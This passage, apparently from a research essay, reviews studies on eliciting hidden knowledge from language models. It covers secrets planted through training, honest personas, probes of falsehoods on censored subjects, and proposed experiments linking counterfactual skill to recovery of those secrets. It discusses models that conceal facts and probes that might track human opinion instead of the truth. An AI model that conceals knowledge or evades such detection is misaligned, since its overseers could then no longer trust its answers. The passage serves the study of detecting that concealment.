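| Casademunt and colleagues | withheld facts | answer, in most cases after training or with examples |
| *Split Personality Training* | an honest report that outsiders would struggle to check | review its own answer in a new role |
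| Harris and colleagues | an honest answer, on sums anyone can check | extrapolate to a new evaluator |

There is strong evidence that eliciting hidden facts from a model doesn't require the model to be skilled at counterfactual reasoning. Several research groups have recovered such facts from models of modest size with methods that involved no hypothetical reasoning. Even if these models had the skill, it is unlikely to be a requirement for methods that don't use it.

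None of these experiments recovered a world model. The best evidence that one can be recovered is still the theorems about agents' choices, which don't require answers to counterfactual questions either.

The evidence is weakest for honest answers that nobody can check. The honest persona comes closest to providing them, since an outside reviewer could see little sign of the quirks it reported. But the experimenters knew what the quirks were, and the closer a test gets to eliciting uncheckable answers, the more it seems to involve asking the model to take on a role or imagine an evaluator. A defender of the threshold claim could reasonably limit it to such answers, since the experiments don't rule out that counterfactual skill matters there.

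### Whether planted secrets are too easy to find

The main objection to this evidence is that a planted secret may be much easier to find than knowledge that humans lack. Brief training on a narrow subject can leave easily detected traces in a model's activations. In an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reading the activations revealed the secret word unrealistically well for this reason. The researchers then added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, and this advantage largely disappeared on direct questions. They warn that secrets which emerge from longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through a model.

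Experimenters also know what to look for. They had the auditor in those tests look for a word, a gender or an instruction, all of which are easy to put into words. The vault's predictor might represent a theft in terms the vault's owner has never thought of, and then no list of candidate answers would contain the right one.

The studies of unplanted knowledge partly answer this objection. Nobody trained Gemma to hide who makes the Volvo B58, and developers censored the Chinese models for their own reasons. Probes trained on simple pairs of honest and dishonest instructions also detected falsehoods about censored subjects, so at least some internal signs of falsehood arise without an experimenter planting them.

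But people already know all these facts. This is hard to avoid because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, researchers can't score a method on questions no expert can answer. Instead, they limit what the questioner can use, for instance by training a probe only on easy questions, and withhold the answers to the hard ones. This tests whether a method works beyond what the questioner knows, but not beyond what anyone knows.

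The difference could matter for the reason Jayabahu gives. On questions that people can answer, the truth is also what a well-informed person would conclude, so a probe trained on those questions might have learned to detect either one. If it learned to detect what a person would conclude, it would be a small evaluation simulator and would fail on questions where people are mistaken.

One way round this is to ask questions whose answers will become known later. A tester could record the answer a probe or an honest persona gives about the result of an experiment that nobody has yet run, then check it against the result. This would separate the truth from current human opinion, although the tester would have to allow for cases in which the model doesn't know the answer.

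### Measuring both in the same models

None of these experiments measured counterfactual skill alongside elicitation success, so they can't show how closely the two are related. They show that elicitation success can vary widely for other reasons. The gap between internal and stated knowledge was much larger for Gemma than for Llama, a model of similar size. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty training nearly tripled the share of facts revealed, and nothing suggests that the training taught the model to reason about counterfactuals.

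Researchers could test the relationship directly by changing a model's counterfactual skill. Dai and colleagues' training, for example, roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's accuracy on causal questions. Researchers could plant the same secret in copies of the model with and without that training, then try to recover it from both with the same probes, oracles and questions. If counterfactual skill helps, recovery should work better in the copy with the causal training. The test would also need a third copy, given an equal amount of training on unrelated problems, because Casademunt and colleagues found that even ordinary chat training can weaken a model's concealment.
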